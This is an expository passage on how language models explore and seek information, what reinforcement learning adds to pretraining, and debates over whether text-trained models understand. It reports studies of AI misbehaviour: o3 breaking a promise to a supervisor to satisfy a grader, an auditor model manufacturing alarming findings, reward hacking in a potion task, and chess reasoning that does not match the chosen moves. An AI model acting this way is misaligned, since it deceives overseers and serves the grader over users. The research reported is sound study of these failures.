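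Qwen2.5-14B could recognise a redundant question, but avoided it only when told to. Testing only whether a model can spot redundancy would not show whether it avoids redundant questions without that instruction. The simulation also leaves a lot out, since the models never wrote a question and the answers did not follow a consistent set of opinions.

### Exploring without being told to

Researchers traditionally study exploration with bandit problems, in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to choose between the one that has done best so far and others that might be better. Suppose one machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%. After five plays of each, the worse machine has won more often 17% of the time, and a player who then commits to it will win less often from then on. After 50 plays of each, the worse machine is ahead less than 2% of the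 time.

In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such problems by describing the game and its history in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and a summary of each machine's results. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often committed early to a worse machine when the prompt had no instruction to explore. Adding one helped, but GPT-4 still had trouble when the payout rates differed by 0.2.

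*Semantic Bandits* (2026) concludes that the meaning of the words in a prompt can also matter, because a model's existing associations with the options bias its exploration. The study measures how many options a model tries, how often it switches, and how much reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. These measures show how much a model explores, but not whether it is testing options deliberately or switching at random. Only deliberate testing fits the definition of information-seeking behaviour.

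Players in bandit tasks are assigned a goal, which is to win as often as possible. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) assigns no such goal. The player is an alchemist's apprentice who can brew six potions. After a short practice with every potion, the player completes six blocks of 24 trials. On each trial, the player chooses any potion, picks two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe was right. A surprise test then gives the player four attempts at each potion and adds two new potions whose recipes can be worked out from the others.

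The researchers compared 175 people from an earlier experiment with 50 runs of each of five models, including Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The people didn't know that a test was coming and earned nothing for learning the recipes.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
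| Variety of choices (maximum 1.79) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Right recipe during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Right recipe in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Right recipe for the new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |

Variety here is the entropy of a player's choices in natural-log units. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

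In the median run, GPT-5 got every recipe right during free choice but only 17% right in the test, or one potion in six. A player who found one recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game would score the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, usually the first on the list, but typically never found its recipe. Its performance depended partly on the wording. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves and kept the rules, its accuracy rose from 7% to 45%, and it tested possible solutions more systematically.

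GPT-5 had played with its reasoning set to the minimum, so the researchers also tested models with step-by-step reasoning. With this change, GPT-5 repeated its last choice 98% of the time and scored 32% in the test. Qwen3 explored more, repeating its choice 69% of the time and scoring 38%. Gemini got every recipe right. Telling GPT-5 to act like a student in the original experiment made little difference. The conclusions also held when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the same online version as the human participants.

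Molinaro and colleagues say GPT-5 and Qwen3 were reward hacking, because the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That description may be too harsh, since nobody had asked for anything else and a player who only wants correct potions should brew the one it knows. The experiment shows what the models do when finding out more has no stated use. Most people explored anyway, much like the monkeys that gave up water for information they couldn't use. Among the models, only Gemini came close to doing the same and learning from it. An assistant that behaves like GPT-5 did here might search well when asked, yet never discover that a better option existed.

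### Games without instructions

Newer models have done much better at a harder kind of exploration. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes a set of games with no instructions or stated objective. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. The player has to work out everything else, including what counts as winning, by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine rules from earlier ones. The designers required that a million random moves shouldn't be enough to win any level except the introductory ones.

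Blind but systematic search can still make progress. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that recorded the states it had visited and used simple visual rules to decide what to try first. It beat the leading language models of the time on a preview of the games. For this reason, the benchmark scores players both on whether they finish and on how few actions they need compared with people.

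People can solve all the games, and the best models' scores rose quickly during 2026.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from The Decoder, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes the results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and his "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026) gives the result for Claude Fable 5.2.

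The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low because this setup discarded its reasoning after every action. The adapted setup preserves a model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 35.2% in the standard one. Much of what looked like a failure to explore was apparently a failure to retain the results, which is a problem with using information rather than seeking it. GPT-4o had a related problem in Twenty Questions, although its prompt still contained the earlier answers.

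In the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Random trial and error can't explain this. But the score doesn't separate actions that test a rule from actions that carry out a plan, and ARC Prize observed that models act about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. GPT-6 Astra could therefore have used fewer actions partly because it carried out its plans better. A third setup, in which it could run its own code, gives stronger evidence of testing. In a maze game with moving guards, it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

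Given these scores, the poor results of 2024 and 2025 are a bad guide to what current models can do. The scores don't overturn the result of the potion experiment, because a model that has to win a game has a reason to explore. The games are also small and predictable, and always have a solution, whereas someone looking into a real problem may not know whether there is anything to find.

### Testing a base model

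Developers had post-trained nearly all the models in these experiments. The 11 in De Lima and Yang's study had instruction tuning, Centaur had its own additional training, and systems like GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra also had reinforcement learning. Grand and colleagues' "Base LM" condition means that a model answers directly, without reasoning or writing code first, not that it lacks post-training. Post-training could explain both why GPT-6 Astra explored and why GPT-5 stuck to a single potion.

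*Search-R1* (2025) makes part of the comparison that could settle this. It used reinforcement learning to teach base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion weights, to query a search engine. The instruction-tuned versions started with higher scores and improved faster, but the base versions reached nearly the same reward in the end, so instruction tuning was evidently not necessary for learning to search. But the training rewarded every model for correct answers, so the final scores can't show what prediction contributed.

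The lower starting scores of the base versions are also hard to interpret. Early in training, the 7-billion-weight base model mostly learned to drop filler words and adapt to the task. A base model that fails such a test may be able to ask a good question but not produce one in the required form. A fair test would have to make a question the likely next thing in the text. Lampinen and colleagues did this for Chinchilla with four worked games, and it could then experiment on a new object.

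A fuller comparison would take copies of one model after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning, and test noticing, asking and using separately:

- For noticing, half the tasks would leave out a fact that the model needs and the other half would include it. A model that asks equally often in both halves has a habit of asking, and hasn't noticed that anything is missing.
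- For asking, the experimenter would calculate the expected information gain of each question, in games where copying the questions from the worked examples would gain little.
- For using, every copy would receive the same informative answers, and the experimenter would measure how much its final choice improved.

Reinforcement learning on search tasks gives a model many examples of searching as well as a reward for doing it well. Training another copy of the model only to predict records of the same kind of searches, with no reward, would help to separate the two effects. If this copy sought information as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning, the problem with ordinary text would be that it contains too few good examples. If it still did worse on tasks where it had to recover from its own bad questions, practice with feedback would be the more likely explanation for the difference.

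## What does reinforcement learning add to a trained predictor?

Practice with feedback changes a model in a different way from reading more text. The difference already shows in a single update.

### One update, step by step

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program judges each answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution. An update has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, drawing each token at random as usual.
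2. The program scores each answer, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each score. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Every weight moves a little in the direction that makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

change in weights ∝ Σ advantage(answer) × slope of log p(answer)

If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a right answer that contains a mistake and its correction makes both more likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

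Pretraining uses the same gradient as reinforcement learning, with a weight of 1 on whatever somebody wrote. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) sketches both procedures as short programs that call the same function to make a token more likely. The pretraining program calls it when the token came next in the data, and the reinforcement learning program calls it when the sequence containing the token earned a high reward.

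When the right answer is improbable, reinforcement learning makes a much smaller correction on average than training on a text that contains the answer. Take an answer of one token, to which the model gives probability p. Training on the text raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Reinforcement learning raises it in proportion to about p(1 − p) on average, because the model has to produce the answer before the program can reward it. With p = 0.005, these factors are 0.995 and about 0.005. Common versions of reinforcement learning enlarge the correction when successes are rare, but if answers are graded only as right or wrong, none of these versions can learn from a group of sampled answers that are all wrong.

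### Predicting grandmasters and winning games

McGoldrick illustrates the two kinds of training with chess. One system learns from a database of grandmaster games and predicts the move a grandmaster would play. The other is an idealised engine that has explored every possible game and picks the move with the best chance of winning. Suppose that in some position 80% of grandmasters retreat, which wins half the time, and 20% sacrifice a piece, which wins 60% of the time. The predictor gives the moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the engine always sacrifices. McGoldrick argues that "next-move predictor" would be a strange name for the engine, and that "next-token predictor" is misleading for post-trained language models, even though they still write one token at a time.

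The analogy overstates what reinforcement learning does. A language model explores only the answers it happens to sample, and it starts from habits learned from text. It also needn't compare its chances of winning when it chooses a move. Training may only have strengthened its habit of sacrificing, much as Lambert's thermostat ends up with a rule that only compares two temperatures.

Experiments with language models that play chess suggest that both differences matter. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), reinforcement learning improved the models' play, but all of them levelled off far below expert strength. The paper attributes this to gaps in the models' understanding of chess after pretraining. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that models played best when they first learned to predict the best move and were then trained with reinforcement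 learning, but their written reasoning often didn't fit the move they chose. Models that first learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning fit their moves. Rewarding good moves evidently doesn't guarantee that a model chooses them for the reasons it writes down.

### Creating abilities or bringing them out

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

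pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, and the same model solves it 60% of the time after reinforcement learning. The trained model is far more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but if each model gets 200 attempts, the base model succeeds at least once 98% of the time and the difference between them is small.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning were much better than base models on the first attempt, but that base models often caught up when they had enough attempts (summarised in Qu, 2026, *Primitives and Paths*). On this evidence, the training mostly shifted probability towards solutions that pretraining had already made possible. However, a model given many attempts can also reach a right answer by luck, particularly if there are few possible answers, so researchers have to check the reasoning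 in a sample of the successes.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by changing how likely a model was to produce a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates before reinforcement learning began. Some copies of each model first went through extra prediction training in which a fifth of the examples were this quotation. Every copy then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for producing the quotation.

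| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Extra training, before | Extra training, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The largest model never produced the line in 10,000 tries and learned nothing, so its size did not make up for lacking an initial chance of success. In groups of eight answers, a model that succeeds 3.5% of the time gets at least one success in about a quarter of the groups, while a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time does so in about 4%.

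A weak penalty for drifting away from the starting model can't explain these failures. With β = 0.1, the best balance of reward and penalty multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which would turn odds of 1 to 200 into 110 to 1. The models fell short because they rarely produced the answer during training.

A reward that gives partial credit can make the search easier. When Clay and colleagues scored answers by how closely their spelling matched the quotation, the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. They also used a competition problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, with (0, 0) counted in both, so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got this right 4% of the time at first.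 Rewarding only the final answer raised that to 10%, while giving partial credit for five parts of the solution raised it to 92%.

Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the original model had almost no chance of producing. Their results support a narrower claim, because both models that benefited from partial credit could already succeed occasionally. They also trained another copy of the maths model away from the right answer, 117, until it never gave it. That copy then learned some of the intermediate steps but still never reached 117. The partial credit also gave the model a good deal of information about the solution to a single problem, which it practised repeatedly.

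They also tried rewards that carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at maths after training with random rewards on 100 maths prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one maths test and got worse on another. OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 86% to about 32% on school maths problems after training with random rewards on 100 maths prompts. Their explanation is that random rewards on narrow material reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write, which helps only if that was usually right. Improvement after reinforcement learning is therefore not always evidence that the model learned from the reward, as the household-game experiments with coin-toss rewards also showed.

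### When the pieces are there but the whole is not

A model may be able to carry out every step of a solution and still never produce the whole solution. Qu studied this case with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 47120 gives 71204 and then 01204. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G.

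Qu trained copies of three small models in different ways, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only if every step was right. The table gives the success rate per attempt on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
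| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |
| F, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |

Models that could do F and G separately almost perfectly, but never combined them, did not improve with reinforcement learning. Gemma, an apparent exception, had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, according to its training logs, and those few successes were enough for reinforcement learning to start from.

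After 100 combined examples, Qwen3 solved 18% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised that to 48%. The training therefore did more than make common successes more common, because the model now solved problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. Qu cites a similar result from 2025, in which Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught models functions f and g separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to compute f(g(x)).

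Qu argues that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning creates abilities, because the effect depends on what the model can do beforehand. That seems right, though the experiment supports one half of the theory better than the other. An occasional complete success predicted improvement well, but skill at the separate operations predicted it less well, since the models in the bottom row improved while still failing almost every test of G alone.

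The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90%. Training has only strengthened something the model could already do at each step, but the chance of completing all ten steps rises from one in ten billion to 35%. The finished behaviour is new for practical purposes, because nobody could find it by sampling the base model. Rewarding only the finished task would never get this training started, but rewarding single steps or shorter tasks could.

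### Reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

Developers normally apply reinforcement learning after pretraining and instruction tuning, but its effects may depend on this order. In 2026 Rachit Bansal and colleagues applied it directly to copies of a model from partway through pretraining. According to Qu's summary, reasoning improved substantially even in fairly early copies. Reinforcement learning alone raised the success rate both on the first attempt and over many attempts, whereas the usual supervised training followed by reinforcement learning mainly concentrated probability on answers the model already favoured. The limit that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from the usual order of training.

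Changing the pretraining text can also give a model habits that reinforcement learning later trains it to rely on. According to Qu, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues found that models improved more under reinforcement learning if they already tended to check their work, backtrack, set subgoals and reason backwards from the answer. More pretraining on text rich in these habits helped models that had stopped improving.

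### Which search skills has training improved?

Looking things up is a clear example of a skill that prediction makes possible and later training improves. The survey by Huang and colleagues divides this skill into six abilities. The evidence for each depends on what the training rewarded and what researchers measured.

| Ability | Training signal | Improvement measured in | Not yet established |
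|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing when to search | Whether the model did better with the tool than without it | Accuracy and cost | Accurate estimates of a search's value beforehand |
| Writing a query | New information at each step, or more of the needed evidence than the original query found | Evidence retrieved | Queries that keep the intended meaning |
| Exploring sources | More varied searches | Coverage and variety | Discovery of the evidence that was necessary |
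| Judging evidence | Checking claims against the source | Detection of unsupported passages | Judging whether a source is reliable |
| Using evidence | Preference for answers that follow the documents | Accuracy and fewer invented facts | Answers that actually depend on the evidence |
| Choosing the next step | Correct final answers, sometimes with credit for economy | Accuracy and efficiency | Next steps that respond to the latest result |

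Not all of these signals belong to reinforcement learning. For example, one method for using evidence learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

A reward for the final answer says little about which search helped. If a model searches three times and answers correctly, all three searches get the same credit, even if one was useless. A method called TRACE instead has a fixed second model, which knows the right answer, estimate the searcher's progress after each turn:

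credit for a search = estimated progress after it − estimated progress before it

TRACE rewards each search by the change in the estimate, so estimates of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 give the three searches rewards of 0.3, 0 and 0.4. This resembles expected information gain, except that TRACE measures the gain after the search, whereas a model deciding whether to search has to predict it. Training on enough measured gains might teach a model to make that prediction.

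Assigning credit more finely doesn't always improve results. In a controlled comparison described in the survey, rewarding only final answers remained competitive with more elaborate schemes, and the coverage of the document collection substantially affected the results. Some learned habits also worked better with one search engine than with another, though models trained with TRACE on a closed collection did improve on the open web.

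The table's last row shows the most revealing gap for information-seeking. A model could learn to search three times and then answer, regardless of what it finds. Huang and colleagues propose testing for this by keeping the question and earlier searches fixed, changing only the latest result, and checking whether the model continues, rephrases, verifies or stops as it should.

A reward for findings can also teach a model to report findings that aren't there. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover behaviour that the researchers had planted through those models' instructions. One reward scored how concerning the results were, and another scored whether Haiku had found the planted behaviour. Under these rewards, Haiku learned to manufacture alarming results or to announce conclusions it hadn't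 established.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and included targets with nothing to find in half of the training. These empty targets matter because an investigator that always finds something isn't responding to evidence. This approach worked better. The model's audit quality rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it almost never raised false alarms.

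### Measuring pursuit of a goal

Success at a task is a poor measure of goal-directedness. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, or succeed by following a habit. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that corrects for ability. They found that goal-directedness in language models was distinct from performance and fairly consistent across tasks, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report. A simple correction of this kind would be:

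goal-directedness = (result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

For example, an agent might have to find the cheapest of ten flights. Separate tests show that it reads and compares prices well enough to save $100 over a random choice. If it checks only three flights and saves $40, it scores 0.4. A weaker agent that is able to save only $40 scores 1 if it saves that amount.

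Arghal and colleagues combined such behavioural tests with an examination of the network's internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of its moves were on a shortest path, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions.

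Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, which it could have learned from text.

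The drop from 100% to 17% is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because the model mostly stopped fetching the key once the key had no use. The remaining 17% suggests that a learned association can compete with the stated goal.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the grid's layout from the model's activations, to check whether its mistakes came from confusion about the map. The best probe correctly identified about 70 to 75% of squares and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. The researchers infer that many failures reflect an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

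That figure probably overstates the evidence. When the goal lies diagonally across open squares, two of the four moves are equally good, so a wrong move can easily appear correct on a slightly inaccurate map. The model's moves also fitted the true grid better overall than the decoded one. Changing the activations affected the model's moves only when the researchers altered all layers at once, so they haven't shown that the model uses the map their probes recovered to choose its moves.

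The goal in all these tests came from the prompt. Such results can show that a model adopts an assigned goal, chooses means that serve it and drops them when they stop helping, but not what the model would pursue without the assignment, or whether its ability to pursue assigned goals came from reinforcement learning. Arghal and colleagues tested only the finished model, and a base model can already play characters whose choices depend on their aims.

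### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may also give a model a goal that no prompt mentions. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader, the program that scores it, will accept. The two strategies look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second strategy reward-seeking. Reward hacking is different: it means earning reward through behaviour the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that steered a boat in circles because this scored points. The program was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it could cheat on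 a programming test but doesn't because the grader might notice.

To separate the strategies, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy to predict invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership values finishing the task. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model ignores the grader, the first copy should behave no worse than the second.

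The researchers put these beliefs into training documents because a statement in the prompt might look like a test. When the prompt described a conflict between users and a grader, some models treated it as a trap and therefore sided with the users.

The models were copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
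|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late copy's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, as if it had already assumed that finishing was what counted.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar but more uneven trend in 14 programming tests with harmless preferences, such as which kind of loop to use. Copies of the model from later in training sided more with the grader against users or developers, but changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. So the training hadn't just made the model more responsive to anything it read about preferences. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points before training that taught it to cheat on tests, and by 86 points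 afterwards.

This experiment tests for goal-directed behaviour under the working definition. The researchers changed what the model believed an action would earn, and its choice changed. The result doesn't show why the model seeks the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues point out that approval might be an end in itself or a way to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further changes to the model's weights. The model may also seek approval only in tasks that resemble its training, and the finding may not apply to released models, which have had safety training.

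Not every model trained with checkable rewards shows the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3's developers have published copies of the model from before and after this training. The results could differ because of the amount or variety of the reinforcement learning, or because of differences between the models, and two cases aren't enough to tell which.

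*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. Researchers could use it to test arguments of this kind.

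Variety in training tasks gives general strategies more chances to earn a reward than narrow tricks. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts, spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind has only 100 chances to earn a reward, while working out what the grader will check could earn one on all 100,000 attempts. Trying to do what the user asked could too, as long as the grader rewards exactly that, so variety alone can't favour one of these general strategies over the other. The difference comes from tasks where the grader accepts something the user wouldn't want, because there the update step strengthens whichever answer the grader accepts.

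## Does learning by prediction from text limit what a model can understand?

Current language models are first trained on text, and several well-known researchers think this limits what the models can understand. Others reply that this objection is based on a confusion. The two sides disagree partly about what "understand" means.

### Two meanings of understanding

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols, which he follows to write answers that look like a native speaker's. According to *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026), Searle concluded that manipulating symbols, however skilfully, isn't enough to understand what they mean. The paper contrasts him with Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether its written conversation could pass for a person's.

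Researchers who test language models mostly follow Turing. Keyon Vafa, whose work on Manhattan directions uncovered an impossible street map, equates understanding with a reliably consistent world model, according to Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025). In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) separates understanding from conscious experience and argues that current models understand, whether or not they are conscious. Masley points out that only people and animals lifted things before there were machines, but nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts. Masley also thinks the choice of word matters, because many people who deny that models think go on to infer that models can't discover anything new.

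People who argue that learning by prediction from text limits understanding may be predicting that models will fail at some task, which experiments can check. They may instead be claiming that a model lacks something even when it succeeds, which no test score can refute.

### The octopus

The best-known argument for a limit comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. They distinguish the form of language, meaning the marks or sounds, from its meaning, which they define as a relation M between expressions e and the communicative intents i that people use them to convey:

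M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as working out what someone intends to communicate with it. These intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. A model trained only to predict text receives expressions without intents, and Bender and Koller argue that expressions alone don't contain enough information to recover the relation between the two, which they call meaning. They conclude that such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

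Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which often came up in similar exchanges. She may find the reply sensible, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

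The bear story is a forecast about performance, and it is wrong for current assistants, which can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that they applied their argument only to systems trained purely to predict text, while most assistants have also had post-training and many have learned from images. They accepted that photographs or records of successful conversations might supply what text lacks.

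But Bender and Koller also underestimate prediction. They say that the amount of text makes no difference, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. A system can instead work out a reply from structure it has inferred, as Othello-GPT worked out legal moves from a board it had never seen.

Code shows the problem more clearly. Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the Java programs on GitHub, without seeing one run, and then has to give a program's output. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output. In their view, though, a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That doesn't follow, because a test stating that a function returns 5 for the inputs 2 and 3 is text like any other, and a model can lower its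 loss on the "5" by learning what the function does.

Text can also narrow down what words refer to. Suppose the messages rank three stones, the dax, the wug and the blicket, by size, but the octopus can't tell whether the ranking runs from large to small or from small to large. There are six ways to match three names to three stones, which is 2.58 bits of uncertainty. The ranking leaves two ways, or 1 bit. If somebody then holds up the largest stone and calls it the dax, the octopus can name the other two. Text alone leaves a gap here, as Bender and Koller say, but it removes 1.58 of the 2.58 bits before anybody shows the octopus a stone.

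For some subjects, learning from text may not limit understanding at all. Bender and Koller acknowledge that people can talk about abstract things such as bank accounts and file systems. In mathematics, what matters about an object is how it relates to other objects, and text can state those relations in full, so it is hard to say what the octopus would miss about prime numbers.

Bender and Koller also argue from the fact that children don't pick up a language from television. In one study they cite, infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds when a speaker visited them, but not when they were played recordings. This is good evidence about how infants learn but weaker evidence about a system that reads trillions of words, since language models have plainly learned grammar without social interaction.

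Bender still holds her view. Fair Observer's *Outside The Box* quotes her as saying of chatbots that "the understanding is all on our end." A better chatbot would not change this conclusion, because her claim is about whether the chatbot understands the text it produces, not how good that text is.

### Does understanding require action?

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, accept that brains and generative AI both learn models that predict their input. They argue that an animal's model also has to keep a body alive, so it must capture how the animal's movements change what it senses. Every movement then tests the model. They consider this testing essential to genuine understanding, and passive learning doesn't provide it.

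In a later article, *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), three of the group, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, write that learning only from human data "may impose a ceiling", because a learner that can't experiment is confined to what people know and express. They ask whether a book about carpentry would enable an AI to make a chair. They also consider the possibility that a large and varied enough collection of data would make action unnecessary. They expect models that learn from sight and bodily signals to have a better grasp of concepts like force and temperature.

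Learning from text limits a model's understanding more in some subjects than in others. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers that didn't cite each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment. This new idea came entirely from existing text, but only a trial could show whether it worked, and a later one found some benefit.

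Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on recordings, and the networks learned how to experiment. This is also evidence against a strict version of the forecast. The argument holds up only for facts nobody has recorded.

The argument also concerns what things mean to the system itself. An animal's model of the world includes what is good or bad for the animal. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) makes the related point that the information computers process means something to their users but nothing to the computers. But it proposes that a system acting to reduce its expected free energy could have standards of its own. It then considers the objection, which no exam result could settle, that such a system would only be a model of an autonomous agent, without the autonomy.

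### Sutton's objection

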